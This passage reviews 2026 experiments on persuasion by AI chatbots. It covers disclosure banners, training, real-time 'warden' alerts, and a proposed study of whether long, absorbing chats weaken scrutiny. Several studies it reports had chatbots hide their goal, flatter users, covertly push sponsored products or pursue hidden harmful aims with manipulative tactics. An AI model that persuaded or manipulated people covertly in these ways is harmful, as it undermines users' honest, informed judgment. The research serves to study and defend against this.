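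In July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Their study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the fact-based instruction from earlier British experiments, which also told the model to hide its goal. A third of the participants saw no warning. Another third saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, saying that they were talking to an AI chatbot and not a person. For the rest, the card also said, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It then named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion.

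Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a warning, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by 6.3 with the disclosure of intent. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but about the same share of those who saw no label also knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so the label added no new information.

People who knew the chatbot's purpose argued back more. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much they had looked for flaws and silently disagreed about half a point higher than people who saw only the label. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, with phrases such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those without a warning. They also wrote slightly more messages, so the smaller shift did not come from leaving early. However, they answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion, so the study cannot show that arguing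 back caused the smaller shift.

The chatbot had no information about which warning people had seen, and it made about two checkable claims per message in all three groups. Roughly the same supply of facts therefore changed opinions half as much when people knew the chatbot's purpose. This counts against the simplest version of the informing view, in which facts persuade regardless of who delivers them. But a warning also gives people information about the evidence. If the woman planning her move learns that her chatbot has been told to promote free buses, she has good reason to suspect that it is leaving out the cities where they failed, and it would be sensible for her to discount its figures.

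A warning can make people harder to persuade even if it doesn't reveal which side a chatbot will take. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The general warning explained that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present information selectively. Participants then had at least three exchanges with a model that usually argued against their view. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the second. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference. The general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 points and the more specific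 one by 3.5.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. Trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which is within the margin of error.

The 48% depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic, then averaged them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On average, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, and the shift without a warning was 8.4 points, which implies a reduction of about a quarter. But the 8.4 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3, so it is a poor basis for a percentage. Neither this study nor the British one had a group that discussed something unrelated, so the shifts may include changes the chatbots did not cause.

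### Warnings that changed little

A general notice about AI bias can have little or no effect on persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, among 2,144 Americans. One group first read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The chatbot persuaded this group about as much as it persuaded people who had read nothing beforehand.

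This notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which did work. The clearest difference is that this notice described a defect in the technology, while theirs described a possible motive. People may already assume that AI makes mistakes without suspecting that the chatbot they are talking to is trying to change their mind. The two studies also covered different topics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

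Flattery is harder to warn against. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

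The AI label again had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

The warnings may still help a little. With the two flattery warnings, people were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations less sure that they had been in the right, and the margins of error extend to about 0.2. The disclosure of intent in the British study had an effect of 0.25. Every participant in the flattery study talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results do not show how much the flattery influenced them. If it influenced them only slightly, even a warning that halved its influence would be hard to detect.

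Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change people's deliberate judgments of a chatbot, while flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which no warning banner reduced. Flattery may also give people less to argue with. A warning can prompt someone to look for flaws in the case for a policy she opposes, but if the chatbot tells her she behaved well in a quarrel, she would have to argue against herself to resist it. Earlier research found that warnings lead people to defend what they already believe, which doesn't help when the chatbot agrees with them.

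A shopping experiment suggests that revealing a chatbot's hidden purpose may not be enough to protect people from its persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue, after secretly designating a random fifth of it as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Only 22% of the people who used the promoting chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told another group in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked each of those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

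That 5.7-point difference could be due to chance. The true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, given the margin of error, but even that would be less than a third of the chatbot's effect measured against random choice. Knowing about a sponsor may matter little when people have no prior opinion to defend and the sponsored book might still be good.

The subject matter is a more likely explanation for the result than low stakes. A political argument contains claims to dispute, while a book recommendation mostly appeals to taste. Low stakes could matter too, since forewarnings have done little in experiments where the issue hardly affected people. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked on issues that people rated as only moderately important, at about 43 out of 100. It also increased counterarguing about as much among people who already favoured the policy as among those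 who did not.

### Training before the conversation

Training could prepare people better than a short notice because it lets them practise. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans either watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI or spend about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. The second group predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between responses. Some of their material showed how models persuade or manipulate. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended hotels.

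The training lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%. A chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people would then persuade about 37% of them. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 4% to 65%. The participants also knew that they would not lose real money. The training raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but those ratings did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear what the players had learned that protected them.

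Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, used a chatbot to deliver the inoculation. The chatbot presented misconceptions about subjects such as binge drinking and dental hygiene, and guided 61 participants in refuting them. Immediately afterwards, the participants read an essay that argued against the truth. Each also read an essay on another subject without any preparation. Their certainty about the truth fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale after the chatbot's lesson and by 2.2 points without one.

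But when the researchers allowed for differences among people and among topics, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The attack was also a fixed text, whereas a persuasive chatbot could respond to the replies people had practised.

### Warnings during the conversation

People don't have to remember a warning if it appears during the persuasion attempt. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings of this kind with a briefing beforehand. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. For example, it warmly described one hotel even though the alternative was cheaper and had better ratings. Some participants read about such tactics before they started. Others saw an animated dog that barked when a separate AI model detected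 a tactic, and offered a question to think about.

People without any help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw the barking dog. Neither the briefings nor a version of the dog that required a written reply before people could continue (63.0%) significantly reduced the rate. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show that briefings are useless or that the written reply did harm.

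The alerts also did not noticeably improve people's own ability to spot manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the alerts did not significantly change how aware of manipulation people said they were afterwards. People flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in them 77% of the time, more than for any other tactic.

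Smith and colleagues tested more detailed alerts with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful goal, such as encouraging risky decisions about money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people could open an explanation of the tactic and the likely motive. The beliefs of people who saw the alerts moved 78% less toward the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of those who didn't.

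That figure depends on alerts drawn from the manipulative model's own plan of its tactics before each reply, which no ordinary user would have. The researchers also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but it hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The figure therefore shows what alerts might achieve with nearly perfect detection.

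*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings from a second, weaker model that had no access to the persuader's plans. This model read the conversation and privately advised the user when it detected possible manipulation. The study's 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire, where to invest, and which files to share with a coding assistant. They chose the option a manipulative chatbot was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without an adviser and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and was not statistically significant there.

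### The cost to accurate information

People who rejected everything a chatbot told them would also do well in most of these experiments. None compared strong and weak arguments for the same position, so they do not show whether warnings widen the gap in persuasiveness between the two. Several do show what happens when the chatbot is honest or its facts are correct.

The best evidence that a warning can be selective comes from Wachowiak and colleagues, because half of each participant's conversations were with an honest assistant. The adviser, a second model, reduced the manipulative assistant's success by 35 points but also reduced the honest assistant's by 8.6, so people followed somewhat less of the good advice too. They may have been relying on the adviser's judgment rather than scrutinizing the advice themselves, and they could also adopt its mistakes. In the hiring task, for example,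 it often misclassified an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Messages about political bias reduced persuasion more clearly. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version also described political donations or statements by the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The chatbot was instructed to stay truthful while correcting participants' economic misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw the message and by 1.20 among those who saw no message, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The message also lowered the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%.

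People who saw this message wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they had become more dismissive. But they argued partly to defend beliefs that most academic economists reject, so more counterarguing is weak evidence, by itself, that a warning has improved anyone's judgment. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, these messages also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots in general.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also weakened persuasion that relied mostly on accurate claims. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of their chatbot's claims as accurate, but the chatbot argued for only one side of policy questions with no single correct answer. People who give less weight to true but selected facts may end up with a more balanced view, whereas people who give less weight to a sound correction stay mistaken.

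Fan and colleagues' training reduced the chatbots' success in the charity and hotel conversations as well as the scam-like one. Among people who agreed to pay, those with training offered more to the charity than those without it ($72 against $62) and less to the chatbot that solicited money without a specific cause ($43 against $61). This hints that trained people were more selective, but the comparisons involve few people and only hypothetical payments. Orchinik and Rand did not test persuasion toward beneficial ends. They found that trust in AI held steady, but someone can trust AI in general and still reject correct information from a particular chatbot.

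### An hour later, or on the fiftieth use

Participants in the two largest tests of warnings against political persuasion could stop chatting after two or three exchanges. Conversations in other experiments were longer, but none lasted close to two hours.

| Experiment | Timing of the warning or training | Length of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Just before, with a banner throughout | 2 to 6 rounds |
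| Orchinik and Rand | Just before | At least 3 exchanges |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Just before | 3 rounds |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Banner throughout | 8 turns |
| Fan and colleagues | Training shortly before | 6 to 10 turns, with no minimum for hotels |
| Smith and colleagues | From the third reply onwards | 7 to 10 user messages |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Whenever the adviser suspected manipulation | 9 to 11 turns |
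| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Before, or when the system detected a tactic | 15 turns, then 13 |

Short experiments can greatly overstate how much a warning protects people in a long conversation. Suppose a warning halves a chatbot's influence for ten minutes and then stops working. A ten-minute experiment would show a 50% reduction in influence. In a two-hour conversation with persuasion spread evenly throughout, the same warning would reduce the total influence by only about 4%.

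Whether protection fades like this depends on how warnings work. If they prompt people to look for flaws, they require attention, and absorption could weaken them. This would fit the older experiments in which a distracting task removed the benefit of a warning. But a warning may instead leave people with a simple belief, such as "this chatbot is trying to sell me something." That belief takes little effort to apply and could last through a long conversation, although it would also make people discount accurate claims. The chatbot experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

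People can also forget a warning or fail to take it in. Even after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's short chats, about one in five people who had seen the disclosure of intent did not recall it correctly, despite the banner. The woman would also have to connect the warning with a passing remark about buses. But in most of the experiments on political persuasion, people knew they were about to discuss a political or economic issue.

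Warnings may also become less effective as people get used to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that this could happen with their disclosure. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded less to computer warnings after seeing them repeatedly, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed this decline.

Ignoring the warning would also usually be harmless. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued its side so rarely that a warning at the start of every conversation would have been relevant less than 2% of the time. By the fiftieth conversation, many users would probably have learned to click past it. An alert that appeared only when a second model detected persuasion could avoid most of these false alarms, but that model would have to recognise one or two persuasive sentences about basic income in an ordinary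 chat about money.

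## How an evaluation could settle the question

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to long or short absorbing sessions with an AI system and then tested their resistance to a new claim. Most of the evidence that absorption weakens resistance comes from studies of distraction and stories. The conversations that provide the contrary evidence may have been too short to absorb participants.

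Several experiments include part of the necessary design. *Just the Facts* randomised people to a single message or a three-round dialogue, but measured belief in the theory they had just discussed. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, some people made small talk before the persuasion began, but only for five turns and with a fellow listener. Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, but not whether people used it for a month or once.

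*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to settling the question. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The first four chats gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested its influence on a new question. When people learned the correct answer after each chat, an accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

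The experiment varied the adviser's accuracy rather than the length of contact, so it doesn't test absorption. But people relied heavily on the adviser from the first chats, and relied on it less only after they had evidence of its mistakes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test absorption, because if people already accept bad answers in the first few minutes, they have little resistance left for a long conversation to weaken.

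### A test early or late in the same session

Suppose researchers recruit people for a two-hour session with a chatbot. Half play a mystery that responds to their choices, and the other half do the much duller task of sorting product descriptions with the same chatbot. After either 10 or 110 minutes, a panel beside the chat shows a 200-word message from a residents' association, arguing that the council should collect rubbish every two weeks instead of every week. The message's arguments are either strong or weak. Everyone then finishes the two hours.

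The evaluation has eight groups, which differ in how long people chat before the persuasive message, how absorbing the chat is, and how good the message's arguments are. Everyone signs up for the same two hours at the same pay, so the groups should start out alike.

The chat contains nothing about rubbish collection, so a longer chat cannot persuade people by giving them more facts about it. The residents' association is new to everyone, so trust in the chatbot should not matter much either. Both versions of the message are the same length and contain the same number of claims. The strong version might cite savings and recycling rates from councils that made the change, while the weak version might cite the opinion of a councillor's neighbour.

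Holding information constant is harder when the persuasion takes place in the chat itself. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this by presenting the same five arguments, each with a supporting fact, as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In the chat and the game, the software tracked which facts had come up and indicated when people had seen all five. Game players felt they had learned less than essay readers did, but they scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later. Researchers should therefore test what people remember instead of asking them how much they learned.

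The drawback of using a separate source is that the panel takes people's attention away from the chat. If absorption makes people less critical only of the chatbot they are talking to, the experiment would miss that effect. A follow-up could have the chatbot deliver the same 200 words. If the result differed from the first experiment's, the cause would probably be trust in the chatbot or continued immersion, rather than a general loss of resistance.

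### What to measure

The main outcome is the argument-quality gap. Participants should rate the proposal as soon as they have read the message, then spend three minutes listing their thoughts about it. The rating comes first because listing thoughts could prompt objections they would not otherwise have had. Raters who don't know each participant's group would then count the objections.

Researchers could measure fact checking by giving each figure in the message a button that opens its source and recording who clicks it. In the weak version, one source might be a survey of twelve people. Participants would rate the proposal again a month later, since attitudes formed with little thought should fade sooner.

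Two questionnaires from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* would help explain a change in the gap. One asks people how much they argued back. In that study, people who had openly disagreed with the chatbot scored 4.58 out of 7 on it, compared with 3.61 for those who had not, so the answers somewhat reflect what people did. The other measures persuasion knowledge, the awareness that someone is trying to persuade. If absorbed people argue back less but still know that the message is persuasive, they probably lacked the attention or the desire to object. If they score lower on both, they may not have noticed the attempt.

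The experiment also needs a smaller group that sees no message. Without it, a gap near zero could mean that people either accepted everything or rejected everything.

### What each view predicts

| Outcome | Absorption lowers the guard | Conversation persuades by informing | Everyday use leaves opinions largely unmoved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-quality gap after 110 minutes, compared with 10 | Smaller, mainly after the absorbing chat | Same | Same |
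| Objections to the weak message | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Checks of sources | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Attitude a month later | Fades faster if the message came late in the absorbing chat | Fades at the same rate in all groups | Fades at the same rate in all groups |
| Effect if reading the message is optional | Readers scrutinise it less late in the absorbing chat | Readers change about as much as people who had to read it | Close to zero on average, because few people read it |

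The first view also predicts that the gap should shrink because weak arguments become more persuasive and strong ones less so, as in the 1976 tuition experiment. If both became more persuasive by the same amount, people would be more agreeable late in the session but no worse at telling good arguments from bad.

The dull chat helps separate the effect of absorption from that of tiredness. If the gap shrinks as much after 110 minutes of sorting product descriptions as after 110 minutes of the mystery, absorption doesn't explain the change. If the gap is already smaller ten minutes into the mystery and shrinks no further, absorption matters but the length of the conversation doesn't.

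The second and third views lead to the same predictions for the main test, because supporters of the third accept that people change their minds when researchers put a persuasive message in front of them. Adding a group that can ignore the message would show where the two views differ in emphasis. If one person in ten opened the message and changed by 0.36 standard deviations, the group's average change would be 0.036, about the size of the stealth effect that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks.

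### How many people it would take

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. Meeting both standards requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80%). The standard error of a difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, is the square root of 2 ÷ n, where n is the number of people in each group. To detect a difference of d standard deviations, a study therefore needs

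people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d².

For d = 0.2, that is about 392 people per group.

A change in the argument-quality gap is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages instead of two. This doubles the 2 in the formula to 4, and the study needs 31.4 ÷ d² people in each of four cells. For d = 0.2, that is 785 per cell and about 3,140 in all. Testing whether the gap shrinks *more* over an absorbing session than over a dull one involves all eight averages, which doubles the number per cell again.

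| Comparison | People per group or cell, d = 0.2 | Total, d = 0.2 | Total, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average shifts | 392 | about 785 | 3,140 |
| Two argument-quality gaps | 785 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Two changes in the gap | 1,570 | 12,560 | 50,240 |

A smaller study would put 785 people in each of the eight cells, or 6,280 in total, and make two comparisons. The gap late in the absorbing chat should be smaller than both the gap early in that chat and the gap late in the dull chat. If both true differences are 0.2, the study has an 80% chance of detecting each one and about a 69% chance of detecting both.

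At two hours each, 6,280 people would chat for a total of about 12,600 hours. That is expensive but not unheard of. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would have involved about 11,500 hours of chat if all 76,977 participants had chatted for the study's average of nine minutes.

Whether 0.2 is a sensible target depends on how large the gap is to begin with. If a strong message moves people by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open argument about basic income did, and a weak one moves them by 0.12, the gap is 0.24. That gap would have to nearly disappear before the study could reliably detect a change. Detecting the loss of half of it would take about 2,180 people per cell, or 8,700 for a single comparison of gaps. If the researchers first found messages with a gap of 0.5, detecting the loss of half would take only about 500 people per cell.

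The choice of topic matters as much as the number of participants. In the 1981 examination study, the gap was only 0.15 among students with little at stake, so absorption could barely reduce it. Rubbish collection would be a suitable topic because it affects most households and most people know enough about it to question a claim.

Measuring attitudes beforehand would also help. If answers before and after correlated at .7, adjusting for the first answer would roughly halve the number of participants needed. But asking about rubbish at the start of the session could put people on their guard, so it would be better to ask a week earlier, among questions on other subjects.

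With 785 people per cell, the 95% margin of error for a change in the gap is about 0.14 standard deviations. An estimate of zero would rule out a large loss of scrutiny but not a small one.

### People who leave, and people who stay for the money

Some participants would leave before the late message, and those who did might be the most argumentative. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 89% of participants finished 21 sessions over a month. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 882 people per cell to end up with 785. Recruiting more people would restore precision, but those who stayed could still differ from those who left.

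Giving both groups the same two-hour session partly solves this problem. People who see the message early keep chatting afterward, so the researchers can tell which of them later leave and compare the people in each group who stayed to the end. However, the message itself might affect who stays. The researchers should also ask everyone who leaves to complete the follow-up survey for full pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether uneven dropout could explain the AI's lasting advantage over human persuaders. The advantage held after the results were reweighted and in calculations of how much the missing people could have changed them.

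Randomisation doesn't remove every kind of self-selection. People who volunteer to talk to a chatbot for two hours may enjoy such conversations more than most, so the results might not apply to those who avoid them. Researchers also can't ensure that someone assigned to a mystery finds it absorbing. The main analysis should therefore compare all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, however absorbed they felt. Comparing those who felt absorbed with those who didn't would bring back the main weakness of the research on stories, because uncritical people may become absorbed more easily.

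Paying participants also makes an evaluation differ from ordinary use. Someone paid to stay for two hours may be waiting for the end rather than enjoying the conversation, and people who often take paid surveys may read closely because they expect attention checks. Kirk and colleagues used a measure that relied less on self-report. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time, and 44% did. An evaluation could test immersion in a similar way by telling people that their paid time is over and seeing who keeps playing.

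Fatigue is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people who planned work with AI agents often checked intermediate results early in the session, but less in the second half. Their trust also rose, from 3.62 out of 7 before the task to 5.54 during it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people seemed to become more likely to switch to a harmful option as they worked through three emotional dilemmas with an AI, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Fatigue, growing trust and absorption could each produce these results.

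The dull chat controls for fatigue only if it is about as tiring as the mystery. It might be more tiring, which would hide an effect of absorption. The mystery might also put people in a better mood, and mood alone can shift attitudes, as Albarracin and Wyer found with distracted readers. Researchers should run a pilot study to find two tasks that differ in immersion but leave people about equally tired and cheerful. A short reaction-time test after the attitude questions could measure whether people were still alert.

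### Consent, harm and debriefing

Participants have to give consent, and the consent form can act as a warning. Jones and colleagues told participants in theirs that the study required some deception. If such a warning keeps people alert for ten minutes but not for two hours, the gap could shrink even if nobody was absorbed. The dull chat also helps control for this, because the warning should wear off in both the dull and the absorbing chats.

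Researchers can reduce the risk of harm in several ways. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, and explained the best choices afterwards. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used invented investment funds, food supplements and charities, and debriefed participants with a video and a compulsory quiz. Excluding vulnerable people is right, but a study that does so may underestimate the effect of long conversations on the people they affect most.

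Measuring attitudes a month later conflicts with prompt debriefing. If researchers mislead someone, they should correct the error the same day, but the correction would also change the attitude they want to measure later. Costello and colleagues' corrective conversations worked, which is ethically reassuring but also shows why researchers could not measure a false claim's lasting effect after correcting it.

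Using weak arguments that aren't false would avoid most of this problem. A neighbour's opinion about bins is a poor reason to change a council's policy, but believing it for a month does little harm. Researchers could show a separate group an invented figure to test whether people notice that it is false, then tell them the truth before they leave. They would not measure that group's beliefs again later.

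### Evaluations in 2026

Akbulut and colleagues' study is part of how Google DeepMind evaluates its models for manipulation. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five turns, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal, and for some participants they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

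In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal of changing people's views. Yet the model was no more successful at changing those views with the instructions than without them. Developers therefore cannot estimate a model's influence just by counting its manipulative replies. Across subjects, the model was most successful on investments and least successful on supplements.

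The evaluation has several features that a test of absorption would need, including real people, random assignment and choices about money. But the model could add arguments beyond those on the cards, so the researchers did not hold information constant. They also did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, and they acknowledge that their measure of success may include legitimate persuasion.

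*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. AISI's comparison of AI with human experts used short text conversations. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which AISI helped to run, lasted much longer, but each conversation took only five to ten minutes.

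| Evaluation | Who the AI tries to influence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people | At least 5 turns |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 people | Three decisions |
| Jones and colleagues | People, including 123 students in the first experiment | Five chats of up to 5 minutes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people in the month-long trial | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks |
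| Carrillo and colleagues | 770 people | Ten turns a week for four weeks |
| *Ψ-Bench* | Simulated clients | 3 rounds, or 6 turns in a side experiment |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Another AI agent | 16 turns, or up to 64 in a pilot |

The last two evaluations in the table use no human targets in their main tests. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had ten language models try to change the minds of clients with invented personalities. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the clients and scored the results. In the six-turn experiment, which tested five models only in debates, stronger models kept improving their scores while weaker ones levelled off sooner. The researchers suggest that stronger models are better at building up evidence over a long conversation. This result compares the persuaders and does not show that the clients' resistance wore down.

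*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests whether one AI agent can change another's position. In a pilot with a single pair of models, the share of runs in which the target clearly changed position rose as the turn limit increased from 8 to 64. The researchers think shorter limits gave the persuading agent too few chances to publish its findings and repeat its framing. More turns can therefore increase influence on a target that doesn't spend an evening absorbed in conversation as a person might, so a similar rise among people would not prove that absorption was the cause.

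### Why simulated users cannot replace people

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) used simulated users, which cost little and never drop out, to generate 6,000 conversations from 40 Reddit posts, with five models and 15 styles of user response. This is a reasonable way to find out which persuasive techniques models use without being told to, but it cannot show whether those techniques would work on people.

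Even in short conversations, simulated users match real people imperfectly. Han and colleagues had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuasive model, then simulated the same people from their descriptions of themselves. The average scores were similar, but the correlation between the human and simulated results was only about .45 to .50. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, so simulation can also distort the persuading model's behaviour.

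Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after each of a chatbot's messages, usually four in all. About half hardly changed their opinion. The rest changed a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary simulated users did not reproduce these patterns. A language model rated how human the conversations and changes of opinion looked. Out of 100 points, real people scored 80, ordinary simulated users about 64, and a simulation that explicitly tracked related beliefs 81.

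That improvement covers only a few turns, and looking human to a language model is a weak test. People tire because they have been awake and concentrating, and they become absorbed because their attention is limited and the conversation takes up most of it. A language model playing a user has no such limit on attention for a mystery story to use up. Its replies may change as the transcript grows, for example because it loses track of earlier messages, but there is no reason to expect it to make the same errors at the same point as a person who has been chatting for two hours.

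Researchers could instruct the model to act tired or engrossed. The result would then depend on how the model portrays such people, when the experiment is supposed to find out how they actually respond. Simulations would still be useful for preparing the experiment, for instance to check that the mystery never mentions rubbish collection.

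## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Some chat apps already suggest breaks, and several laws require companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a person, although no experiment has settled whether absorption weakens resistance to persuasion. Every such safeguard rests on an assumption about how chatbots influence people. A break helps if long conversations reduce scrutiny, whereas a rule against false claims helps even someone who is fully alert. While the cause is uncertain, it makes sense to prefer safeguards that would help whether or not absorption weakens resistance. The burden a safeguard imposes also matters, because most ordinary conversations contain no attempt to persuade anyone.

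### Break reminders in apps and in law

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, using a pop-up that asked whether this was a good time for a break and included a button to keep chatting. Character.AI went beyond reminders in October 2025, when it announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end these chats for them the following month.

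New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The official text, New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, but does not require a suggestion to take a break. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day and that users cannot sue under the law.

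California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a break reminder, but only for users the operator knows are minors (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). For other users, operators must identify the chatbot as artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering tools, so the woman planning her move with a general assistant would probably get no reminder. Accounts differ on when the two-hour reminder is required. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as mandatory after more than two hours of continuous use. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion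 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists it among the measures for users who show signs of excessive dependence. On that reading, an absorbed user without such signs could chat all evening without getting a reminder.

| Rule | Who gets the reminder | When | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | They are not communicating with a human |
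| California | Known minors | At least every three hours | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| China | Users of emotional companion services, perhaps only those showing signs of dependence | Every two hours of continuous use | How long they have been using the service |

### What a reminder can change

No published trial appears to have tested whether such reminders make people scrutinise claims more. Lawmakers mostly had a different aim. The New York legislator Alex Bores says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the reminder interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment". But a user could become less attached to an AI companion and still believe a false statistic from it.

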